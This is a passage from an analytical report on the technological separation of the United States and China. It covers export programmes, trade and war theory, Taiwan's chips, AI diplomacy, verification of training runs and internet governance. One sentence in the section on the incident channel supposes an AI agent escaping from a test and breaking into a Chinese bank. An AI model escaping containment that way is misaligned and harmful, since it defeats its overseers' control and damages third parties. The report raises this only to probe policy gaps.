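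Models cross the divide more easily than chips because anyone can copy a model file, while chips have to be manufactured and shipped. But American closed models rarely reach China legally, so most of the open exchange runs in one direction. The Week reports that China has also begun to restrict foreign travel by leading AI scientists and executives.

### Rival offers to other countries

Both powers want other countries to build on their technology. The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a complete package. Under the terms published in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, each group must offer hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. American content should make up at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value, and Americans must normally own most of the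 company behind the model. The programme excludes companies from "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China, and also excludes any open-weight models those companies have developed.

The terms leave some room for other countries' ambitions. In exceptional cases, a local company may supply most of the hardware or the model for its home market. A buyer also doesn't have to take the whole package.

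The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026) reports 78 applications. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department named the first 33 groups on 16 November 2026, the day of the data-centre rule. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the American government's new official term for AI. Applications for a second kind of group, formed around a single sale, opened on 30 November. The U.S. Department of Commerce explains that these groups need to cover only the layers the sale requires.

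Chosen groups get help from American diplomats, faster decisions on export licences and referrals to government lenders. One possible source of money, according to the law firm Pillsbury, is an initiative that the Export-Import Bank began in May. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could approve deals that companies would make anyway. Salesforce says that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so the warning may apply to its package. Faster licences would help hardware sellers, though the government's own controls cause the delay.

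The State Department has a related programme for allies, meant to speed up trade in AI materials, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

China's main offer is cheaper, because anyone can download its open-weight models for free. Hiebert adds that Beijing provides equipment, software, training and loans together through its Digital Silk Road, a programme of technology projects abroad. In many African and Asian countries, these models would run on networks that Chinese companies have already built.

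In July 2026 China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Caixin Global (2026) reports that it is independent of the United Nations and has 29 founding members, including Russia, Pakistan, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Brazil. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says its purpose is cooperation on safe and fair AI. Membership is weak evidence of a Chinese sphere, since joining does not oblige a country to buy Chinese chips.

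Four months later, Washington began to require licences to export advanced chips to five countries, including Indonesia and Brazil. The stated reason is the risk that the chips will end up in Chinese hands, and the rule does not mention WAICO. Indonesia and Brazil now find it harder to buy American hardware than they did in the summer, which could make Huawei's more attractive.

### One ministry's choices

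Suppose the agriculture ministry of a country allied to neither power wants a service that answers farmers' questions in the national language. It plans to run the service on 64 advanced chips.

| Layer | American choice | Chinese choice | Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, perhaps with licence conditions | Huawei Ascend | Possible but expensive |
| Data centre or cloud | Amazon, Google or Microsoft | Alibaba or Huawei | Possible, unless the chip licence forbids it |
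| Model | A closed service or an open-weight model | Usually open-weight, such as Qwen or DeepSeek | Easy with open weights |
| Links to other software | MCP | MCP | Already shared |
| Connection to farmers | The internet | The internet | Already shared |

The choice of chips constrains the ministry most. American chips can come with conditions, as a deal with Qatar shows. The deal, described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), allows up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. In return, Qatar accepts rules on who may enter the sites or use the chips remotely, and identity checks on customers. Two-thirds of the chips are for data centres that American companies run. A ministry with 64 chips would attract much less attention. Its chips would total about 1 million TPP, so even if it rented them all to a Chinese company,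 it would be far below the new rule's threshold, which EconoTimes gives as 12 million. But in Indonesia or Brazil, its supplier would still normally need a licence.

Buyers don't need an American licence for Huawei's chips, but using them carries a different legal risk. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using them anywhere in the world could violate American export controls, because Huawei probably made them with American technology. A week later a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system based on Huawei's Ascend chips, but the government withdrew the statement within about a day. Huawei may also have few chips to export, since ABC News reports that Chinese demand still exceeds supply.

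The ministry could buy 32 chips of each kind, but it would need two sets of kernels and engineers who could deal with faults like those Yu found. That would make little sense for such a small service.

The choice of supplier in one layer can also restrict the choice in another. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, used Huawei equipment until it sought closer ties with American suppliers. It agreed to remove the Chinese hardware, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. A ministry that put its Nvidia chips in a building with Huawei's network equipment might also face a demand to remove the Huawei equipment.

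The ministry has much more freedom in choosing a model. It could run Qwen on its Nvidia chips, much as Singapore's national AI programme did in 2025 when it based a model of Southeast Asian languages on Qwen. The American export programme would not supply a Chinese model, but its limits apply to what the sellers provide. A ministry that bought only hardware could probably install Qwen itself, unless the contract or the licence forbade it.

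Chinese content rules would hardly affect answers about rice blight, but the ministry should test the model on land disputes and other political subjects before farmers use it. The project's most valuable part would be its own collection of questions and good answers in the national language. If the ministry later had to give up Qwen, it could use the same collection to adapt a French or American model, and its MCP connections would still work. Replacing the chips would require a new purchase, possibly a new licence, and months of work on the software that runs the model.

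## Whether separate spheres would calm or worsen the rivalry

Chips, cloud services and chatbots are already separating into an American and a Chinese sphere. Some analysts expect this to speed up the AI race and raise the risk of war. Others expect the two powers to have fewer reasons for conflict as they depend less on each other.

### The two arguments

The argument that separation feeds the race has three premises:

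- Each side sees less of the other's progress, assumes the worst and speeds up.
- War would destroy trade, and the fear of losing trade restrains both governments. If they trade less, they have less to lose.
- Researchers in the two countries stop working together, including on safety.

The argument that separation calms the rivalry also has three:

- Shared supply chains and networks let each side cut off the other, spy on it or seize something it needs.
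- Fear of this makes both governments more hostile and could lead one of them to use force.
- Separate systems would remove the fear along with the dependence.

Both arguments could be partly right. China could become safer from American export controls and also know less about American AI.

### Trade and war

Statistical studies of trade and war disagree largely because they measure dependence differently. *On Economic Interdependence and War* (Morelli and Sonno, 2017) reviews the main ones. John Oneal and Bruce Russett measured trade relative to the size of each economy and found that countries that traded more had fewer military disputes. Katherine Barbieri measured the share of each country's total trade that went to one partner. She found that equal dependence reduced the risk of conflict, but heavy dependence raised it in several of her analyses.

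Morelli and Sonno's own measure of dependence divides two countries' imports from each other by their total imports. If they buy $60 billion from each other and $600 billion in total, their dependence is 0.10. If they move half of their mutual trade to other suppliers, it falls to 0.05, although neither country imports any less. Lower dependence was associated with more military disputes, even after they accounted for alliances, political systems and other differences. This suggests that the United States and China lose some restraint when they replace each other with other suppliers.

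But the effect weakens with distance, and the two countries are on opposite sides of the Pacific. States that expect to fight may also stop trading first, which would make trade seem to prevent conflict more than it does. Morelli and Sonno reduce this problem by using trade figures from four years before each dispute, but a rivalry can last much longer than that.

### Why expectations matter

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that governments care less about how much they trade now than about whether they will be able to trade later. A simple example shows why. Suppose that a moderately dependent state gains 10 if its partner keeps trading and loses 30 if the partner cuts it off. For a heavily dependent state, both numbers are twice as large. The expected value of staying at peace is then:

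| | 90% chance that trade continues | 40% chance that trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate dependence | 6 | −14 |
| Heavy dependence | 12 | −28 |

If the state could seize what it needs through a war that left it 15 worse off, it would choose war only in the bottom right-hand cell. Heavy dependence makes peace more attractive when the state trusts its supplier and less attractive when it doesn't.

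Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States before Washington cut off the supply in the summer of 1941. That December, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, partly to protect its advance on the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

Copeland examined 40 crises and wars between great powers from 1790 to 1991. He judged that economic ties mattered in 30 of them and that his theory fitted 26 of those 30 (86.7 per cent). In a roundtable on his book (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*), the political scientist Benjamin Fordham objects that this count leaves out rivals who stayed at peace. If trade helped keep Britain and the United States from fighting after their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96, Copeland's method would miss it. Fordham also questions how Copeland divided history into cases, since he counts the Cold War as 11 and the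 Napoleonic Wars as one. He adds that assassinations had helped bring uncompromising leaders to power in Japan, and that other leaders might have responded differently to the same loss of oil.

These are good reasons to ignore the 86.7 per cent, but they weaken the basic idea less, and Fordham himself calls that idea sensible. Copeland also describes a "trade-security spiral", in which each state, by trying to depend less on the other, makes the other doubt that trade will last. American chip controls and Chinese mineral controls fit this well, particularly now that the two governments suspend some of them for only two months at a time.

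### Taiwan's chips

The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan's chip factories protect it from invasion. ISDP's *The Silicon Shield Erosion* explains that China may hold back because a war would cut off chips it needs, and that the United States may defend Taiwan because it needs those chips too.

China still has a lot to lose from invading Taiwan. It gets up to 60 per cent of its imported chips from the island, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Has the Shield Become a Snare?* But American export controls already keep it from buying the most advanced chips, which matter most to AI, so an invasion would deprive it of few such chips that it can legally buy now.

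*Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, disputes the claim that China could solve its chip shortage by capturing the factories, which some people see as a reason for it to attack. The article says China could not run them without American and allied equipment and support. It adds that Beijing wanted Taiwan long before there was a chip industry, so chips would probably not stop an attack if Taiwan formally declared independence.

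China might gain from the destruction of Taiwan's chip factories. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed deterrence by sabotage, argues that an invasion of Taiwan would damage Western AI much more than China's, because the West depends on the island for its best chips. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that computing power was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan in about a third of the most recent Intelligence Rising games, and that the Chinese side took over TSMC's factories by force. The takeovers set Western companies back significantly. In some games China got the factories working again, which the Council on Foreign Relations considers impossible.

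Taiwan's chips are therefore probably a minor influence on whether China attacks, but separation is making that influence more dangerous. Each Chinese factory that replaces a Taiwanese supplier reduces what Beijing would lose in a war. TSMC's factories in Arizona could similarly give Washington less reason to defend the island, although the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) argues that closer cooperation on chips could strengthen the American interest in Taiwan's security.

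### What each side can see

Separation hides some kinds of progress more than others. As Chinese companies switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, Washington loses sales and licensing records that help it estimate China's computing power. But open-weight models remain easy to test, and secret military systems were hard to see even when the two countries were on better terms.

Researchers who work together also learn what their colleagues in the other country take seriously. These ties have weakened, but the extent depends on the measure. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that American-Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Knight's *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS* reports that American and Chinese laboratories collaborated on 141 of the 5,290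 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. The year before, they collaborated on 134 of 4,497, so the share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent although the number rose slightly.

Politics may not be the main cause of the decline in international co-authorship. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) shows that between 2018 and 2022, the share of China's papers with foreign co-authors fell in all 20 fields studied, by only 2.7 percentage points in engineering but by 17.3 in psychology. Security restrictions target technology with military uses, so they should have reduced co-authorship more in engineering than in psychology. A more likely explanation is that China now has many more researchers who can work with one another at home. In machine learning, however, *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links the decline in international work since 2020 to fewer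 papers co-written by American and Chinese researchers.

Copeland's point about expectations seems to apply to science too. In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS announced that they would reject papers from institutions under American sanctions. They apologised and reversed the decision four days later, but the China Association for Science and Technology still refused to count papers at that year's conference as academic achievements. Although the threat of exclusion was brief, it led some Chinese researchers not to submit work.

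A proposed US rule could cause a larger break. It would bar federal funding for scientific collaboration with China and is due to take effect in December 2026, according to Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), which cites the Washington Post. NASA's funding has had a similar restriction since 2011. American researchers may lose the most insight because they already pay less attention to Chinese work. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) found that Chinese researchers cite American papers far more than Americans cite Chinese ones.

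Better information does not always slow a race, since rivals who learn that they are nearly level may take less care over safety. But in a crisis, a government that overestimates its rival could attack for no good reason, as the United States might have done because of the supposed missile gap.

The evidence that separation harms safety research is thinner. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, a study of about 5 million papers, found that joint work has more influence, but this may be because the best researchers are more likely to find partners abroad. The figures also cover AI as a whole rather than safety. A laboratory in Beijing can use a safety method published in California without a Californian co-author, but it is much less likely to hear about an unpublished accident there.

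### Whether separation removes the causes of conflict

The Cold War is the closest historical test of the argument that separation calms a rivalry. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little and never fought each other directly. But they built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, so separation didn't prevent an arms race. It also didn't stop spying and copying. Soviet engineers built their own versions of IBM's computers.

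Kempkey and colleagues give other reasons why Cold War proxy conflicts did not become direct wars between the superpowers. The two governments communicated, had hours to decide and understood each other's nuclear red lines. Even so, they sometimes barely avoided war. Two AI powers could be just as separate but have much less time to decide.

A state whose networks ran on different software from its rivals' would have less reason to fear that its cyberattacks would spread back to it, but its enemies' attacks would also be less likely to reach it. In 2017 Russian military hackers hid a destructive program called NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread around the world and hit companies in Russia too, including the oil company Rosneft. The risk of harming Russian companies didn't stop the hackers, so fear of such accidents is probably a weak restraint.

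### What separation would cost

Many widely quoted estimates of the cost of fragmentation concern trade or finance in general, not technology. The World Economic Forum's *Trade and Financial Fragmentation Spreads Beyond Rivals as Costs Mount* (2026) gives a worst-case figure of $6.9 trillion, which covers tariffs, investment limits and exclusion from payment systems, according to NERA, a consultancy that supplied the analysis. A figure of 7 per cent of world output, from a 2023 paper by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff, also concerns trade in general, according to FXStreet. *The Price of De-Risking*, a 2024 IMF study by Cerdeiro, Kamali and colleagues, does too, and models China and OECD members relying less on each other.

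Two other studies come closer to the subject. *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (OECD/WTO, 2025) surveyed companies about how much data rules cost them and whether safeguards increased customers' trust. It then combined the answers with data on trade barriers in a model of world trade. The survey is a weak point because it had 25 responses from Japan but only 9 from the United States, and three-quarters of the responses came from larger firms.

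*Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues, 2021) estimates the economic cost if rivals almost stop trading high-tech goods. The estimate combines the lost trade, the waste when countries make things that others make better, and the slower spread of knowledge. It counts cars and other transport equipment as high-tech but leaves out services such as cloud computing, so it is at best a rough guide to the cost of dividing AI.

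| Source | What separates | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Data flows between blocs | Just over 1% worldwide |
| OECD | Data flows between all countries | 4.5% worldwide |
| Cerdeiro and colleagues, 2021 | High-tech goods and knowledge | About 5% in many economies |
| Cerdeiro and colleagues, 2024 | General trade between China and OECD members | 1.8–4.5% worldwide |
| IMF staff, via FXStreet | General trade | 0.2–7% worldwide; 8–12% in some countries if technology separates too |
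| World Economic Forum | General trade and finance | Up to 6.4% worldwide |

In the model, requiring companies to store data at home would reduce world output by less than 0.1 per cent if copies could still go abroad, but by 4.6 per cent if the data could not leave. Abolishing all rules on data flows would also reduce output, by nearly 1 per cent, because customers would trust companies less. Letting data flow with safeguards has the best result, a gain of 1.8 per cent.

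Who pays depends on whether other countries have to choose a side. The IMF's 2021 study gives these long-term changes in output if the United States and China stop trading high-tech goods. They include only the waste from making things in the wrong places:

| Country | Others trade with both | Others must choose |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −0.4% | −0.7% |
| China | −0.6% | −1.4% |
| Japan | +0.1% | −1.0% |
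| South Korea | +0.1% | −2.0% |
| Germany | 0.0% | −3.3% |
| Malaysia | +0.4% | −1.5% |
| Mexico | +0.4% | +0.8% |

Germany and South Korea would lose more than either rival if they had to choose between the two, while Mexico would gain because its American customers would buy less from Asia. In the World Economic Forum's worst case, countries outside the main blocs, most of them developing economies, lose 10.7 per cent of output. The OECD/WTO study estimates much smaller losses for such countries when data flows divide between blocs, but only because it assumes they can keep exchanging data with everyone. Within countries, broken trade links hurt poorer consumers most, according to the IMF paper described in Daily Sabah's *Fragmentation could cost global economy up to 7% of GDP*.

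The threat of losing technology trade probably does little to prevent war. A war between nuclear powers would cost the United States far more than the few per cent of output at stake in that trade, so a government willing to risk one is unlikely to hold back for the sake of high-tech imports.

### The most dangerous kind of separation

Separation is probably most dangerous when it is partial, unpredictable, and affects goods that the other side can't soon replace. A state that relies on those goods still depends on its rival but no longer expects the supply to last, so it has a reason to act while it can. Advanced chips and refined rare earths are the closest examples. Losing contact between the two sides' governments and researchers at the same time would increase the danger, because each side would find it harder to tell a bargaining move from preparation for war.

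Separate chatbots and shopping apps inconvenience users and cost companies money, but they give neither government much reason to fight. Complete separation of the AI stack might be safer than the present mixture, since neither side could then cut off the other. But it would take many years, and both countries would remain vulnerable to sudden cut-offs in the meantime.

The case for predictable controls is fairly strong, because it holds whether trade restrains states or makes them feel vulnerable. It is much less clear whether complete separation would be safer than today's partial dependence. The Cold War is a single case, and most of the statistics come from countries that had neither nuclear weapons nor anything like AI. There is also some evidence that cut-offs are less dangerous than Copeland's theory implies. In the four years since the main chip controls began, China has responded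 with mineral controls, subsidies and negotiations, and has not used force to get the chips.

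## Agreements that could restrain the race and keep networks connected

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at each of their three meetings in 2026. By early December they had agreed to keep talking and to warn each other of some dangers, but neither government had accepted a limit on what it may build.

### Four kinds of agreement

States can try to restrain an arms race with four kinds of agreement:

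- A communication channel lets governments warn or question each other. It restricts nothing.
- A declaration is a public promise without legal force.
- A limit allows a weapon or an activity up to some level. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia deploy 1,550 nuclear warheads each, until it expired in February 2026.
- A ban allows none.

A communication channel needs a shared interest in avoiding misunderstandings and someone who will answer. A declaration also needs clear terms, because it is hard to show that a government has broken a vague promise. Limits and bans usually need verification too, so that each side can check that the other is complying. One exception is the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, which has largely held without inspectors, probably because armies had little use for such lasers.

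A ban on racing for advanced AI would be much more tempting to break. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which each year of mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, a year of racing alone is worth 4 and a year of mutual racing is worth 2. Suppose that one state cheats for T years before the other finds out and races as well, and that the contest lasts N years. The cheat gets 4T + 2(N − T), while honesty would have brought 3N, so cheating pays if

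T > N/2

In a ten-year contest, a country cheating on a treaty would have to hide it for more than five years, but if it expects a decisive breakthrough in two years, thirteen months would be enough. Inspections that would protect a treaty while AGI seems far away may therefore be too slow once AGI seems close.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and announced no agreement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement, and the limit it sets is fairly clear. Nobody can check compliance, but neither leader has much reason to hand this decision to a machine. However, the statement doesn't cover software that detects an attack or recommends a response, so a president could act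 on a model's mistake without violating the statement.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold new talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The talks took place in September. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes them as the first such dialogue, overlooking the earlier talks in Geneva. After Xi visited Washington that month, the White House announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November.

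The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Suppose an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank. A quick warning would help the bank, but it might also reveal a software flaw that American spies were using. Without a definition, officials in Washington could decide that the break-in did not count as an incident.

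The channel's supporters compare it to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States used the hotline to explain that its aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship, not to join the fighting. But a hotline works only if both sides use it, and China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. CBS News reported that in September 2026 the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which may do more than the AI channel to prevent a war.

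The two governments describe the purpose of their talks differently. China's account of the September meeting, quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), mentions jointly preventing the misuse of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026) cites analysts who said that terrorists using AI could threaten both countries, but that substantial cooperation was unlikely soon because both also see AI as a key area of economic and military competition. Even cooperation against terrorists could be difficult, because the most direct way to keep capable models away from them would be to restrict open-weight models, and Chinese companies make the best ones.

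By American accounts, the presidents went further in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Voice of America found no mention of that agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

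Bessent described the agreement in more than one way. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. If an officer orders an attack and the drones then choose their own targets, the attack breaks the broad version but complies with the narrow one. "Involved" is also vague, since it covers an officer who approves 1,000 targets in a day without checking them. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the agreement in writing.

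### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 members that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. In early September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls a first step towards treaty talks. A conference in Geneva that November was supposed to take the next step.

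The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the proposal weakened during the week:

| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
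| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, or perhaps some other instrument |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that mainly restates existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" until the end. An expert group will now draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and members will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". Løvold, who favours a treaty, thinks countries that want one must now pursue it elsewhere. The outcome keeps a treaty possible, but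 Russia and the United States can still veto one in 2028.

The United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Those laws require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever the weapon. Most governments at the conference replied that nobody wrote the laws with automated targeting in mind.

Deciding which weapons to ban is also hard. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, defines autonomous weapons as ones that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. This definition includes the automated guns that have protected warships from missiles for decades, so the Red Cross wants to ban only some autonomous weapons, such as those that target people, and restrict the rest. China has proposed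 banning weapons that, among other things, nobody can switch off once they start. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so this ban would be easy to accept but would change little.

Supporters of a treaty could avoid the veto by working through the UN General Assembly, where no country has one and a majority could start negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records the result of a vote there in October 2026. Countries that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines left the CCW process in the 1990s and wrote their own treaty. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did. In 2025, five of Russia's neighbours decided to withdraw from it because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the great powers could similarly make the weapons less acceptable and reduce the number of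 buyers, but countries that expect to fight a great power would face the most pressure to leave it.

### The military AI summits

A separate series of summits aims only at voluntary principles for AI in armed forces. It has still lost support from the countries that matter most:

| Summit | Countries that endorsed the text | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60, including the United States and China | Israel attended but did not sign. Russia had no invitation. |
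| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60, including the United States | China |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 that attended | The United States and China |

The texts became more specific over the three summits, which may explain part of the decline. The Hague summit produced a short call for responsible use, while the 20 principles in A Coruña covered matters such as clear chains of command and testing. Relations between Washington and its European allies had also worsened. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said the governments in A Coruña faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible rules but did not want to bind themselves while their adversaries remained free.

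### Why AI is harder to verify than missiles

Long-range missiles are large and spend years in silos, submarines or trucks, so inspectors could open a hatch and count them under New START. The treaty gave every missile its own identification number and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. It still broke down, since inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and Russia refused to resume them after invading Ukraine.

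A trained model is a file, so a state can destroy one copy in front of inspectors and keep another on a disk that fits in a briefcase. A software update can also let a drone act without human approval, with no visible change to the drone.

Inspections could also leak the technology they are meant to monitor. A missile inspector can count a rival's warheads without learning much about how to build one. An inspector with full access to an AI laboratory's code and weights could copy most of what makes the laboratory valuable. A leading developer would therefore be less willing to allow an inspection the more it could prove.

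### What inspectors could check

The machines are easier to monitor than the models. Several laws and proposals use 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as a threshold for the training of a powerful model. An Nvidia H100 can do almost 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second and in practice manages perhaps 40 per cent of that. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a training run of that size would take:

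| Chips | Power | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 7.9 years |

A site that draws 140 megawatts uses as much electricity as more than 100,000 American homes. It needs a substation and large cooling equipment, and satellites can find it. Power records could show how heavily the site is being used, but not whether it is being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. A site that draws 1.4 megawatts looks like many other buildings, but it would take almost eight years to complete the same training run. Monitoring is therefore most useful for the largest training runs.

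This advantage shrinks with time. By one estimate, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months. At that rate, three years of progress would let the small site match the original model in about four months. A treaty would have to keep lowering its threshold, which would bring more and more ordinary data centres under inspection. A state could also link several medium-sized sites, though this would be somewhat slower.

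Inspectors could count chips as well as buildings. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, so a register could track each one from the factory to its owner. A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres through glass fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem nearer.

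Such checks require trust in whoever designs them. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden ways to track them or turn them off. Nvidia said they did not. American lawmakers had proposed tracking chips to catch smugglers, but China saw it as a possible weapon. A register based on Nvidia's sales would also miss Huawei's chips.

Inspectors would need more than a chip count to learn what a data centre has computed. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would give an inspector the training data, the settings and saved copies of the model. The inspector would repeat a few short, randomly chosen stretches of the training and check that the results matched the fingerprints. This takes far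 less computation than repeating the whole run, and both sides could do the work in a sealed facility to protect the developer's secrets. But the method cannot detect training on chips that the inspectors don't know about, and no two rival states have tried it.

Even perfect monitoring of training would do little to restrain the military use of a finished model. Maven's target selection used no more computing than a large company might, so monitoring electricity use might not distinguish a war from ordinary business. Records of who approved each strike would be better evidence of human control, but armies would probably share them only after an accident, if at all.

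### Who runs names and addresses

Agreements about the internet's foundations have been more successful than those about AI weapons. Engineers, companies, campaigners and governments jointly manage names, addresses and technical standards, an arrangement that diplomats call multistakeholder governance. The US Commerce Department had the final say over changes to ICANN's master list of domain endings until it gave up that power in 2016. Governments now advise ICANN but do not control it.

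Russia and China have long wanted governments to have more power over the internet, preferably through the UN's International Telecommunication Union. Project Liberty's *The rise of the Splinternet* (2025) warned that a UN review in December 2025 could change how the internet is governed. The General Assembly instead reaffirmed the multistakeholder approach and made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. The forum cannot make binding decisions, so the main achievement was keeping the management of domain names and IP addresses with the organizations that already handled it.

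This arrangement survives distrust because it passes all three tests. Countries share an interest in it because they all want email to reach the right machine, and a country that cheats mostly makes itself harder to reach. The line is clear because two networks can't both own the same address. Verification is nearly automatic. Anyone can look up a name from several countries and compare the answers, and network operators around the world can see a false route within minutes.

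Promises about what people may do online have none of these advantages. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in September 2024, UN members committed to refrain from internet shutdowns and to work against fragmentation. The Compact is not binding. India accepted it but has continued to impose local shutdowns, usually on the grounds that they help keep order. Monitors can easily detect shutdowns, but governments lack a shared interest in avoiding them. A government that fears a riot may care more about preventing it over the next few days than about honoring the Compact.

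A narrower promise might work better. In 2017, the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of former officials and experts, proposed that nobody should attack the "public core" of the internet, which includes its routing, name system and undersea cables. China and Russia could accept this and still block websites. The weakness is attribution, because a crew that cuts a cable with its ship's anchor can claim it was an accident.

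### Coalitions for an open internet

Some Americans have concluded that universal agreements achieve too little and that democracies should make their own. In 2019 Richard Clarke and Rob Knake, two former White House officials, proposed an Internet Freedom League whose members would let data move freely among themselves and refuse some connections to countries that censored the internet or sheltered criminals. At first, members would block only companies and organisations that helped cybercriminals, and most traffic would continue. In 2022 a task force of the Council on Foreign Relations declared the era of the global internet over and recommended that the United States and its partners build a trusted zone for data.

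These ideas stem from a reasonable complaint that China blocks Google and Facebook while Chinese companies sell to the world through the open internet. If a country lost foreign customers because of its censorship, its government might reconsider the policy.

The objection is that a league that blocks outsiders would itself divide the internet. People under censorship would be cut off from foreign services by both their own governments and the league, and their governments could blame the league. The threat of being blocked might also persuade countries that still use the common name system to build their own, as seizing Russia's addresses in 2022 might have done if it had gone ahead. Many countries would not want to choose sides. India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa all stayed out when the United States, the EU and some 30 other countries launched the Declaration for the Future of the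 Internet in April 2022, even though the declaration doesn't threaten anyone with disconnection.

The objection is much weaker against a coalition that binds only its members, for example to keep data flowing and refrain from shutdowns, because outsiders lose nothing they had before. But such a coalition can struggle to keep its leaders. In January 2026, the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments it had helped found in 2011.

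### Which agreements could survive distrust

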